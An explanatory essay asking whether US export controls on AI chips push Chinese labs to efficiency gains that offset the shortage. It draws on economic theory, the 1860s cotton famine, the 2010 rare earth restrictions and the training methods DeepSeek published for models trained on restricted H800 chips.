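# Whether compute scarcity drives algorithmic innovation that offsets it

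## What the claim says and how it can be tested

An AI model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a developer sets by running a vast amount of arithmetic on specialized chips. Compute is the amount of calculation a developer can perform, which depends on how many chips it has, how fast they are and how long they run. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, and the US government has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. Chinese developers have kept releasing strong models despite this, and DeepSeek is the usual example. A popular explanation of its success is that the shortage helped, because engineers who could not get enough chips invented methods that need fewer.

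That explanation contains three claims. Inducement is the claim that scarcity leads developers to make efficiency gains they would not otherwise have made, where efficiency means capability per unit of compute. Offset is the claim that these extra gains make up for the missing hardware, in full or in a specified share. Diffusion is the claim that when chips become plentiful again, the methods developed because of the shortage run on more hardware and reach more developers, and capabilities spread faster than they would have without the shortage.

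A shortage of compute might induce a lab to produce real inventions that do not offset the shortage, so the lab still falls further behind. Anyone who argues from "a Chinese lab published a clever method" to "the export controls do not work" needs to show that the inventions offset the shortage. A clever method on its own is only weak evidence even that scarcity induced it, since labs with plenty of chips publish clever methods too.

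### Where compute goes

Researchers measure the compute used in a training run in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. Training compute produces the model, inference compute runs the finished model for customers or the developer's staff, and experiment compute tests research ideas, often on smaller models, before anyone commits to a big run. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates these uses and warns that his economic model of AI research covers only inference compute, so it cannot show whether a lack of training or experiment compute would hold research back. Discussions of chip shortages should make the same distinction, because a better training recipe may not reduce the cost of serving users, and a lab that serves its users cheaply can still lack the chips to test its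 next idea.

Much of the engineering in this field concerns the resources that one operation, called attention, uses during inference. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and nearly all these models use a design called the transformer. Each layer of a transformer computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. To process the newest token, the layer multiplies that token's query with the key of every earlier token, which gives a relevance score for each. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one, then adds up the values using those weights. If the newest token is "she", most of the weight may fall on a woman's name several sentences back.

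A model writes one token at a time, and the keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the software stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. Each new token adds a key and a value at every layer, so the cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. In a model with 80 layers whose keys and values hold 8,192 numbers each, at two bytes per number, each token adds 2 × 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or about 2.6 megabytes. A text of 100,000 tokens fills 262 gigabytes, more than three times the memory of an Nvidia H100 chip. Most current designs store far less because engineers have worked hard to shrink the cache. The chip also has to read the cache from memory for every token it writes, so memory capacity or speed can limit a developer well before arithmetic does.

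### Effective compute and the size of a gap

Hardware and efficiency combine in a simple product:

E = H × A

H is physical compute, A is algorithmic efficiency relative to some fixed baseline, and E is effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares a fleet of hardware with better algorithms to a larger fleet without them. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that between 2014 and 2023 the physical compute behind language models grew about a millionfold and better methods contributed a further factor of 22,000, for a combined gain of about 22 billion. Ho and colleagues were wary of the 22,000 figure, which is an extrapolation larger than any gain they could observe directly in their data.

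Suppose a lab has 1 unit of hardware, its rival has 8, and both start with an efficiency of 1. The rival's effective compute is then 8, and the lab can match it only by becoming eight times as efficient as the rival. If both adopt a published method that doubles efficiency, the lab's effective compute rises from 1 to 2 and the rival's from 8 to 16. The lab has a better model than before, but the rival still has eight times as much effective compute. The lab can close the gap only with efficiency gains that the rival lacks, and if it publishes its methods, it loses that advantage once the rival copies them.

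The lab does much better if its target is fixed, such as matching the model its rival has today. If efficiency rises sixfold a year and the lab's hardware stays constant, its efficiency grows by a factor of 6^t in t years. To offset an eightfold shortage of chips, it needs 6^t = 8, so the shortage delays it by t = ln 8 / ln 6, or about fourteen months.

But the rival's compute may grow too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. If the rival keeps up that rate, the lab's hardware doesn't change, and both improve their methods at the same pace, the eightfold gap in effective compute becomes fortyfold after a year. So a lab can reach last year's frontier on schedule every year and still fall further behind. People who cite the fourteen months and people who cite the fortyfold gap may agree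 on all the facts.

### How fast efficiency improves anyway

The delay depends on the yearly gain, which nobody can observe directly. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated it from 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on how well they predict text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older collection. They used a scaling law, a formula in which prediction error falls as a model's parameter count N and its number of training tokens D rise. For each passing year, they multiplied N and D by constant factors, so that a newer model behaves like an older one with more parameters and data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two factors combine into a single one for compute. On their preferred version of the formula, the compute a developer needed to match an existing model fell by half in 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3. That is a gain of about 2.7-fold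 a year.

This figure covers only the period up to 2023 and only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, so it misses later techniques for making a trained model reason at length. It also cannot separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data. New methods and bigger training runs tended to arrive together, which makes it hard to estimate how much each contributed.

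A newer estimate gets around the narrow tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted a statistical model that places every AI model on one capability scale. They then assumed that capability C depends on training compute F as

C = k ln F + b

where k is the capability that comes from scaling up and b reflects the quality of the methods. To find k they compared larger and smaller models within three generations of Meta's Llama family, since models of one generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among models at the capability frontier, leaving out those trained on a stronger model's outputs, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability is then exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about sixfold.

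The weak point is k, the yearly gain, because estimates of it vary widely. One Llama generation implies a fourfold gain, another fivefold and the latest twentyfold, and the researchers could not explain why the latest differs so much. Their overall range is 1 to 50. When they tracked the models with the best methods for their size, instead of the most capable models, they got a ninefold gain, with a range of 3 to 40. Tadepalli pools four estimates from different sources, including the falling price of running open models and progress in image recognition, and gets about 2.5-fold. The table shows how long a lab with constant hardware would need, at each rate, to make up an eightfold shortfall against a fixed target.

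| Estimate | Yearly gain (range) | Years to make up eightfold (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7× (1.8–6.3) | 2.1 (1.1–3.6) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, most capable models | 6× (1–50) | 1.2 (0.5 to never) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, best methods | 9× (3–40) | 0.9 (0.6–1.9) |
| Tadepalli, pooled | 2.5× (1.5–7.5) | 2.3 (1.0–5.0) |

Some published estimates are higher. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of threefold to sixtyfold per year. The top figure matches the estimate in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the model that reaches a given capability level with the least training compute, whether or not someone has reached that level before.

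The sixfold annual gain is an average over scales, and the 2025 study had too little data to show whether a method that saves a lot at 10^25 FLOP saves as much at 10^21. If it does not, a lab with few chips gains less than the average. A more basic limitation is that these rates cover the whole field over years in which the leading labs' compute kept growing, so they describe how fast efficiency improves even without a compute shortage. A lab under export controls that improves sixfold in a year therefore appears only to have kept pace with the field.

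### Why scarcity might lead to invention, and why it might not

The idea that scarcity leads to invention is older than AI. The British economist John Hicks wrote in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "itself a spur to invention", particularly invention that uses less of whatever has become expensive. Economists call this induced innovation. The historian H. J. Habakkuk used the idea in 1962 to explain why American industry mechanized faster than British industry in the nineteenth century. He argued that American workers were scarce and expensive, so machines that replaced them paid off sooner. Robert Allen has similarly argued that the spinning jenny spread quickly in Britain and slowly in France and India because British wages were higher.

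Standard growth models often predict that research will favor the abundant input over the scarce one. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, identifies two opposing forces. The price effect favors inventions that help with the scarce input, because savings on it are worth more. The market size effect favors inventions for the abundant input, because they can be used with more of it. Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. When substitution is hard, the price effect is stronger and research goes toward making the scarce input more productive, whereas easy substitution tends to direct research toward the abundant input.

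Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, examines the total amount of technological advance rather than its direction. He finds that the effect of scarce labor depends on how a new technology changes the marginal product of labor, which is the output that one more worker would add. Scarce labor encourages advances if the technology lowers the marginal product, as when a machine takes over a worker's task, and discourages them if the technology raises it. In both cases, technology shifts in a direction that is biased against labor.

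The test becomes fairly concrete when chips take the place of labor. Let V(E) be the value a lab gets from effective compute E = H × A. If V grows like the square root of E, an extra chip adds more value when methods are better, so efficiency and chips are complements. A shortage then weakens the incentive to improve methods, because a method that doubles the output of every chip is worth more to a company with a million chips than to one with ten thousand. If V grows with the logarithm of E, as measured capability seems to, an extra chip adds the same value whatever the methods are, and a shortage doesn't change the incentive. Scarcity encourages invention only if V flattens out faster than the logarithm. This would be true of a lab that wants to match a known model or serve a fixed number of users and has little use for anything more, but probably not of a lab racing for the frontier.

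The claim also has to explain why firms weren't already using the better methods. In the simplest economy that Acemoglu considers, every firm already uses the technology that suits it best, so small changes of technology in response to a shortage add nothing to net output. Scarcity can drive technological advance only under some further condition, such as knowledge spilling over from one firm to others, or a supplier developing a technology once and selling it to many. Knowledge does spill over in AI, because labs publish methods and competitors read them. Scarcity could therefore induce innovation, but the same spillovers pass the gains to the rival with eight times the chips.

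A change in the direction of research can be mistaken for a change in its rate. Suppose a lab with a hundred researchers loses access to chips and moves thirty people from collecting better training data to shrinking the KV cache. It then publishes many more papers on efficiency, but we can't tell from those papers whether the lab as a whole learned more that year than it would have otherwise.

### What the same lab would have done with more chips

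Measuring the offset means comparing a lab's efficiency gain with the gain it would have made without the shortage. Say a lab ends up with one eighth of the hardware it had planned on, and its efficiency rises sixfold over the next year. If it would have managed sixfold with all its chips, the shortage induced no innovation and the offset is zero. If it would have managed only threefold, the shortage doubled its efficiency, which makes up for one of the three doublings of hardware it lost, an offset of one third. If more chips would have allowed more experiments and an eightfold gain, the shortage reduced the lab's efficiency as well as its hardware. An outside observer would see the same sixfold gain in all three cases.

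Researchers can't observe how the same labs would have done with more chips, so the evidence has to come from comparisons. They can compare a lab before and after a dated restriction, but algorithms already improve three- to sixfold a year, so almost any lab will look more inventive afterwards. They can also compare it with labs that had plentiful chips in the same period, but labs differ in talent, money and aims. Older supply shocks in other industries have cleaner before-and-after records, but their lessons may not apply to AI. A workaround for a defect found only in the restricted chips is hard to explain without the restriction, so it is decent evidence that scarcity changed the direction of innovation, though not necessarily its rate. Survivorship bias affects all of this evidence, because labs that failed for lack of chips left no well-known models to study.

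It is also uncertain how much export controls reduced Chinese labs' access to compute. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that Chinese firms had opportunities to stockpile chips before rules took effect, and that Nvidia redesigned chips to fall just under the legal limits. Some labs may therefore never have been very short of compute, in which case their work can't show how a shortage affects innovation.

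### US chip controls, October 2022 to November 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls in October 2022. They covered advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and the equipment for making advanced chips in China. They also restricted Americans from supporting some Chinese chip production (Caixin, *Export Restriction Timeline*, 2025). Nvidia responded with the A800 and the H800, the chip DeepSeek used. In these versions for China, Nvidia cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second.

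On October 17, 2023, BIS updated the rules to close gaps that had become apparent over the year, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The new thresholds were based on a chip's total processing performance and its performance relative to its size, and they covered the A800 and H800. Nvidia responded in November with the H20, which has fewer processing cores than the H100 but fast memory, so it suits inference better than training. Late in 2024, BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and added 140 entities to its list of restricted firms.

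US export policy changed several times in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that would also have limited Chinese access to chips through foreign data centers. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The government required a license for the H20 that spring, then in August approved sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip in return for 15% of the proceeds. According to the Congressional Research Service, Chinese officials then raised security concerns about the H20, so at least some of the pressure against buying American chips came from Beijing.

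Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in other countries' data centers until BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access on November 15, 2026, which took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, roughly 750 H100s. The rule also adds license requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned customers, and repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license.

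## Two earlier supply shocks: cotton in the 1860s and rare earths in 2010

Two older shortages are better documented than the chip controls are so far. In the 1860s the American Civil War cut Britain off from most of its raw cotton, and in 2010 China restricted its exports of rare earths, a group of 17 elements used in magnets, catalysts and batteries. In both cases economists compared patent counts before and after the shock, both in the technologies or industries it hit hardest and in others it mostly spared.

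### Britain's cotton famine

Britain could not grow cotton, and in 1860 it bought 77% of its supply from the American South and 17% from India. When the American Civil War began in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded the Southern ports. Imports fell sharply, and by 1862 India was supplying 74% of the remainder. *Necessity is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon 2014; final version in *Econometrica*, 2015) studies how inventors responded.

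Indian cotton was the only substitute available in bulk, but it was awkward to use. Its small seeds clung to the fibers, and American saw gins, the machines that removed seeds, tended to cut the fibers to pieces. Middlemen added dirt and salt water to make the cotton heavier, and shippers pressed it so tightly that mills had trouble loosening it. Three kinds of machinery dealt with these problems: gins, openers and scutchers (which loosen and clean the fibers), and the parts of carding machines that remove dirt.

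Hanlon compared patents for these three groups with patents for 19 other types of preparation and spinning machinery between 1855 and 1876. He used difference-in-differences, subtracting the wartime change in the other 19 groups from the change in these three, so that anything affecting all textile inventors equally cancels out. The logarithm of patents rose by 1.13 more in the Indian cotton groups, giving them about three times as many patents as if they had followed the others. As a check, he repeated the calculation for all 1,540 possible sets of three groups out of the 22. Fewer than one in a thousand showed an effect as large.

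Patents can be worthless, so Hanlon separately counted those whose owners paid an expensive fee to renew them after three years. Fewer than 18% did. The number of renewed patents rose by a similar proportion, though with more statistical uncertainty. There is similar evidence in the order books of Dobson & Barlow, a machine maker in Bolton, which list no gins before the war and then four different designs in four years.

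This was a change in the direction of invention, and there is some evidence that the rate rose too. An earlier draft, Hanlon (2013), compared cotton with wool, linen and silk, which used similar machinery but did not lose their supply of raw material. Cotton patents rose during the war relative to patents for the other three. The first jump, in 1861, probably came from ideas that inventors already had and now found worth patenting, but in most versions of the analysis the peak came in 1864, late enough for inventors to have developed new ideas.

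Inventors mostly found ways to use the substitute, and did much less to use cotton in general more efficiently. Patents for combing machines did not rise, even though these machines wasted more cotton than any others. This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because mills used combing mainly for finer cloth and may have done less of it during the war.

The new machines did not come close to replacing the lost cotton, and output fell by as much as half. The 1861 census counted 456,646 cotton workers in England and Wales, and hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or worked short hours. Hanlon points out that imports fell too far, and mills ran down their stocks too much, for the main cause of the slump to have been a glut of unsold cloth, which one later historian blamed instead of the blockade.

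His figures for waste give a rough idea of how much the machines helped. He estimates that mills lost 22% of the weight of Indian cotton in 1862 and between 15.5% and 17.9% in 1866–1868. A pound of Indian cotton therefore gave 5–8% more yarn than in 1862, though part of that gain came after the war. Waste is only one part of productivity, and better gins may also have brought more usable cotton to market. But we can learn very little about the offset from a count of inventions, since patents tripled while the measured saving stayed in single digits.

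### Why the price of Indian cotton recovered

Indian cotton became abundant compared with American cotton, so its relative price should have fallen. But Acemoglu's theory allows for a recovery, because inventions that make the abundant input more useful also raise demand for it. In the version of the model in Hanlon's earlier draft, c is the price of each kind of cotton, Z is its quantity and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. While machinery stays the same, the relative price follows

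c_India / c_US ∝ (Z_India / Z_US)^(−1/σ)

and once inventors have fully responded, it follows

c_India / c_US = (Z_India / Z_US)^(σ − 2)

Suppose σ is 2 and Indian cotton becomes four times as abundant relative to American cotton. The relative price of Indian cotton first halves, then returns to its original level. If σ is above 2, the relative price ends up higher than it started.

The actual price behaved much like this. It reached its lowest point in early 1862, began to rise that October, and stayed at or above its prewar level until 1874. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more abundant relative to American cotton, but these crops were too small to interest inventors, and their relative prices mostly stayed low. The recovery began before gin patents peaked, which is slightly awkward for the theory. Hanlon replies that many improvements to openers and carding machines already existed,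 and that traders could store cotton for up to a year while waiting for better gins. Nobody has measured σ well, either. An existing estimate is 1.96, and Hanlon's own is above 5.5 but imprecise.

After the war, British production recovered almost at once, although imports of American cotton stayed low through 1870. Patents for the Indian cotton machines were back to their usual share by 1867, and India's share of British imports had returned to its prewar level by the late 1870s. India kept exporting large amounts of cotton, but much of it went to continental Europe after the Suez Canal opened in 1869. British firms sold textile machinery all over the world, so Hanlon suspects, but did not measure, that mills in Europe, Japan, China and India that depended on Indian cotton benefited most.

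### China's rare earth restrictions

In 2009 China mined 98% of the world's rare earths. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72%. In September, during a dispute over a fishing boat, it halted shipments to Japan. Prices rose 10-fold to 45-fold, depending on the element. China lifted the quotas in 2015, after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, examined how this affected the industries that use rare earths. They collected about 30,000 patents that mention these elements or related technologies, and used the language model GPT-4 to assign each patent to an industry and identify those that save or replace rare earths. To score each industry's exposure, they multiplied the amount of each element it needs, including what its suppliers need, by a rating of how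 hard that element is to replace, and added up the results. They then tested whether more exposed industries outperformed less exposed ones in the same region after 2010.

Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than another had 7.4% more patents of this kind after the shock. Its exports grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster, its output per worker 0.16 points faster, and its total factor productivity (output relative to the labor and capital used) 0.19 points faster. In China, where manufacturers still had plenty of rare earths, the more exposed industries showed no clear increase in these patents, and their total factor productivity grew more slowly than that of other Chinese industries.

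Electric cars and wind turbines, which both use rare earth magnets, were also growing quickly in these years. To account for this, Alfaro and colleagues controlled for each industry's total patents, subsidies and foreign demand, and compared the same industry inside and outside China. The surge in patents also faded after China lifted its quotas in 2015, which a boom in green technology would not explain. The patent result looks solid, but the result for total factor productivity is weaker, and the effect on American exports was distinguishable from zero only when they were compared with China's. All these figures are comparisons between industries, so they can't show how much total innovation rose.

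In the rare earth case, inventors found ways to use less of the scarce input. In January 2011 General Motors filed a patent for a magnet coating method that cuts the use of the rare earths dysprosium and terbium by at least 20%. Daesung Electric, a Korean firm, redesigned a position sensor to work without a rare earth magnet and cited the price rise as a reason. Acemoglu's theory predicts this difference from the cotton case. Mills could replace American cotton with Indian cotton fairly easily, so inventors focused on the input that had become abundant. Rare earths are hard to replace. In eight of the twelve manufacturing industries studied, the elasticity of substitution between rare earths and labor was below one, the range in which the theory predicts that inventors will focus on the scarce input.

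To estimate the offset, Alfaro and colleagues built a model of world trade and ran it with and without innovation. The table shows how much the Chinese restrictions reduced consumption in each case and what share of the loss innovation offset.

| Region | Loss without innovation | Loss with innovation | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 0.076% | 0.021% | 72% |
| United States | 0.039% | 0.009% | 77% |
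| Japan | 0.047% | 0.012% | 74% |

An offset of about three quarters is the strongest figure history offers to anyone arguing that innovation makes up for scarcity. But it comes from a model, and the researchers set one of its key parameters to reproduce the patent response they had already found. In the model, innovation reduced China's gain from the restrictions but did not eliminate it. Chinese consumption rose by 0.03%, compared with 0.12% when technology stayed fixed.

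### Objections to the Habakkuk thesis

Older evidence for induced innovation is weaker because it doesn't come from a sudden shock. Habakkuk argued that scarce labor drove American mechanization, but the United States differed from Britain in many other ways. American interest rates were high, so capital was scarce too, and it is not obvious why manufacturers would replace one expensive input with another. The economic historian Peter Temin disputed several of the thesis's assumptions, including that land had no use outside farming.

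A rival explanation, from the economist Erwin Rothbarth in 1946, attributed the efficiency of American industry to its larger market. If he was right, American firms invested in better methods because they could use them at a greater scale, and by the same logic, labs with plenty of chips would have more reason to improve their algorithms.

Inventions also differ in how hard they are to make. If labor-saving machines were the easiest ones to invent in the nineteenth century, engineers would have invented them whatever wages were. The same doubt applies to cotton. British firms had done little work on gins before 1861, so there may have been easy improvements left to find. Hanlon also concedes that the new designs may have come from learning by doing, as machine makers gained experience with equipment for Indian cotton. In that case the shortage still caused the inventions, but through practice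 rather than a deliberate shift in research.

### How far AI chips meet the same conditions

British mills could buy Indian cotton in bulk as a substitute, while Chinese labs have had partial substitutes. Nvidia's export versions, like Indian cotton, were the same kind of product with a known defect, such as slower links between chips, and Huawei makes chips that can replace some of Nvidia's. But Britain could keep buying Indian cotton, whereas the US government later banned the H800, one of those export versions, and also restricts China's access to chipmaking equipment. New supplies of rare earths were also slow to arrive. Mines outside China took years to open and then produced less than planned, which is partly why manufacturers redesigned their products.

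Time is less of a problem, because the chip controls have now lasted four years. Gin patents peaked two to three years into the war, and the rare earth quotas lasted about five years. A shortage is also more likely to drive innovation if people expect it to continue, because research yields returns slowly. In August 1862 *The Economist* warned that Southern cotton might be scarcer and more expensive "perhaps for ever", as many people doubted that the South could produce as much without slavery. The US government has sent Chinese labs mixed signals, especially in 2025, but they would have been reckless to plan on unlimited American chips.

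Both responses also needed firms that could invent. Textile technology made up over 11% of British patents, and the companies that redesigned magnets and motors included Toyota and General Motors. Chinese labs have capable engineers too, but AI researchers test their ideas on the same chips that are in short supply, so a shortage can slow the research that might offset it. This problem was much smaller in both historical cases. An engineer in Bolton did not need American cotton to design a gin for Indian cotton, and a carmaker can test a new magnet with a small amount of material.

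The effect of a shortage also depends on how much production relies on the lost input. Rare earths are a tiny part of manufacturing costs, which is one reason the losses in the table are small even without innovation. Raw cotton was the mills' main input, and losing it cut their output by up to half despite a burst of invention. Compute is much closer to cotton, so the three-quarters offset for rare earths is a poor guide to how much of a compute shortage an AI lab could offset.

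Invention has far more room to make up for missing chips than it had to make up for missing cotton, provided that the shortage speeds up improvement in AI methods rather than slowing it. A mill that wasted nothing would have got only 28% more yarn from a pound of Indian cotton than mills did in 1862, because yarn cannot weigh more than the cotton that goes into it. AI methods have no such obvious ceiling, and most estimates put their improvement at two- to ninefold a year.

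## DeepSeek's models from V2 to R1, trained on restricted chips

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 as a subsidiary of High-Flyer, his algorithmic trading fund. The lab released V2 in May 2024, V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. R1 is a version of V3 that reasons at length before it answers.

DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on the H800, the export version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips. The company published its methods in unusual detail, so readers can check which ones work around the slower links and which only save compute.

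### What the H800 lacked

The H800 does the arithmetic of AI training about as fast as the H100. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia complied with the 2022 rules by reducing the chip's speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulations but hardly at all for AI. It also slowed NVLink, the connection between chips in the same server, from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. The H800 therefore lost more than half its link speed, while the export version of the older A100 lost only a third, going from 600 gigabytes per second to 400.

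Large models do not fit on one chip, so they are split across several, which have to keep exchanging intermediate results and are idle while they wait for data. Sending a gigabyte in one direction takes about 2.2 milliseconds over the H100's link and 5 over the H800's. Nvidia's cuts did not affect traffic between servers, which goes over a separate network, InfiniBand, at about 50 gigabytes per second for each chip.

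The restriction was milder than American officials had intended. According to Gregory Allen, in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, they expected Chinese buyers to fall back on a chip from 2017. Instead, Nvidia turned finished A100s into export models by blowing fuses on them, and made the H800 with a minor redesign. These chips were so similar to the originals that there was almost no demand for smuggled originals while the export models were on sale.

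DeepSeek was also short of chips. Its engineers designed a network that could connect 16,384 of them but installed just over 2,000 because of what Zhao and colleagues call "policy and regulatory constraints."

### Latent attention

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention in V2 to shrink the KV cache, the model's memory of earlier tokens. This method stores a short summary of each token, and the model computes the keys and values from it when needed.

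DeepSeek gives the dimensions in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). In each layer, a token arrives as a list h of 7,168 numbers. The layer has 128 attention heads, which each run the attention calculation separately, with a key and a value of 128 numbers each. A standard design would therefore store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 calculates this instead:

c = D × h

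keys = K × c, values = V × c

The model learns the matrices D, K and V in training, and c has 512 numbers. The compression is called low-rank because all 32,768 numbers in the keys and values depend on those 512. For each token, the cache holds c and 64 numbers that record the token's position, or 576 numbers per layer. With 61 layers and two bytes per number, each token takes up 61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes, or about 70 kilobytes.

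The model can compute attention scores without rebuilding the keys. The score for a query q is the dot product of q with K × c, and the model gets the same number by multiplying q by the transpose of K and taking the dot product of the result with c. According to DeepSeek, models with this design perform about as well as those with standard attention.

| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens |
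|---|---|---|
| V3 with standard attention (calculated) | 3,998 KB | 400 GB |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 52 GB |
| Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B | 328 KB | 33 GB |
| V3 with latent attention | 70 KB | 7 GB |

The cache is 57 times smaller than it would be with standard attention, but this overstates the advance because few large models still used standard attention by then. Llama and Qwen let several heads share one key and value, an approach Google researchers had published before DeepSeek released its first model. V3's cache is about five to seven times smaller than theirs, partly because V3 has fewer layers.

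Latent attention reduces the cost of inference on any chip, and other labs have since adopted it. It does not compensate for any weakness of the H800, because Nvidia did not change the chip's memory. A lab with few chips has more reason to want latent attention, so the shortage may have contributed to its development, but nothing in the design shows that it did.

### Fine-grained mixture of experts

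After attention, each layer passes every token through a feed-forward network, which holds most of the model's parameters. A mixture of experts replaces this network with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. A router scores every expert for each token and selects the few with the highest scores. The model can then have a huge number of parameters while doing little arithmetic per token.

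Mixture-of-experts dates from 1991, and Google used it in large language models before DeepSeek existed. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) made two changes. It split each expert into several smaller ones and used more of them at a time, which takes the same compute but allows many more combinations. Choosing 2 experts out of 16 gives 120 combinations, while choosing 8 out of 64 gives about 4.4 billion. It also set aside some shared experts to process every token, so that the others do not all have to learn the same common knowledge.

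DeepSeek's 16-billion-parameter model matched its conventional 7-billion-parameter model, which was trained on the same data, while using about 40% of the compute. In an early test, a 145-billion-parameter version matched a conventional 67-billion-parameter model with 28.5% of the compute.

V2 has 236 billion parameters and uses 21 billion of them per token. V3 has 671 billion and uses 37 billion. Each of V3's mixture-of-experts layers has one shared expert and 256 ordinary experts, 8 of which process any given token. Training V3 takes about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 394 billion for a conventional 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B.

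If the router keeps choosing the same experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Earlier designs penalized the model for this during training, which can make it worse at its main task. In V3, DeepSeek adds a small adjustment to each expert's score. The adjustment goes down when the expert gets too many tokens and up when it gets too few. It affects which experts the router picks but not how much weight their outputs get.

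Dai and colleagues say their changes are meant to make experts more specialized, and do not mention export controls. The design saves compute in general, but it makes slow links a bigger problem because tokens have to travel between chips to reach their experts. A lab concerned only about the H800's links might well have stayed with conventional models.

### Training in 8-bit numbers

Labs usually train models with 16-bit numbers. V3 does most of its matrix multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed. Using 8-bit numbers also halves the data chips send when they pass tokens to experts.

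DeepSeek's format loses precision because it has only three bits for a number's digits, with one for the sign and four for the size. Between 8 and 16 it can represent only whole numbers, so 10.4 becomes 10. Its range is also narrow, so the software has to rescale numbers before converting them. If a whole matrix shares one scale, a single huge value can turn the small ones into zeros. DeepSeek uses a separate scale for each group of 128 intermediate results and each block of 128 × 128 parameters, so an extreme value affects only its own group or block.

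Adding up the results also reduced precision, because Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H800, keep only about 14 bits when they add products of 8-bit numbers. In DeepSeek's test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached almost 2%. V3's software therefore moves the running total to a 32-bit register after every 128 products. In trial runs, the training error stayed within 0.25% of its level with 16-bit numbers.

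This method works around a hardware flaw that American labs' H100s also had. The A100 cannot do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so DeepSeek could use the method only because it had newer chips. Nvidia had already promoted 8-bit training and supported it in software before V3. According to Zhao and colleagues, V3 was the first large open model trained this way.

### Overlapping communication with calculation

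V3 spreads the experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers. At every such layer, tokens have to travel to their experts and back. DeepSeek found that these transfers took about as long as the calculation, so chips that did them in turn would have spent about half their time waiting.

DeepSeek's solution is a schedule called DualPipe. Training runs each batch of text forward through the layers to make predictions, then backward to work out how to adjust the parameters. DeepSeek divides the layers into 16 stages on different chips and splits each batch into small pieces. DualPipe pairs the forward step of one piece with the backward step of another, so that a chip calculates for one while the other's tokens are moving between chips. It also feeds pieces in from both ends, which shortens the idle time when the pipeline fills and empties. Zhao and colleagues measured about 2 seconds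 of this idle time in each 20-second training step.

This requires the chips to hold two copies of the parameters, and 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 (15%) still do nothing but move data.

DeepSeek also limits each token to experts on at most four servers. InfiniBand carries one copy of the token to each server, and NVLink passes it to the chips that hold its experts. In practice the H800's NVLink moves 160 gigabytes per second and InfiniBand 50, so a token can reach an average of 3.2 experts per server without NVLink becoming the bottleneck. The H100's faster NVLink would raise that to about seven. DeepSeek therefore tuned the design to the H800, but it mainly addresses the network bottleneck between servers, which labs with H100s also face.

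DeepSeek's clearest response to the H800 was to avoid tensor parallelism in training. In this technique, several chips share the work of a single layer and constantly exchange partial results. Zhao and colleagues explain that they did not use it because it is inefficient with limited NVLink bandwidth. Without it, DeepSeek had to save memory in other ways, such as recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them.

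DeepSeek's engineers also tried to reduce traffic by inventing a logarithmic number format that kept more accuracy than ordinary 8-bit numbers. They dropped it because converting to and from it could add 50–100% to the time.

But DeepSeek's engineers were already working around slow links before the controls. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes a cluster of 10,000 A100s that the group designed in 2021. To save money, they bought a cheaper version of the chip and put one network adapter in each server, where Nvidia's standard server had nine. The cluster delivered about 80% of the performance of Nvidia's standard system at roughly half the cost, but its chips communicated slowly. The engineers therefore wrote software that sent results to the server's ordinary processor and added them up there while the AI chips kept calculating. This halved the training time of one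 image model compared with standard software.

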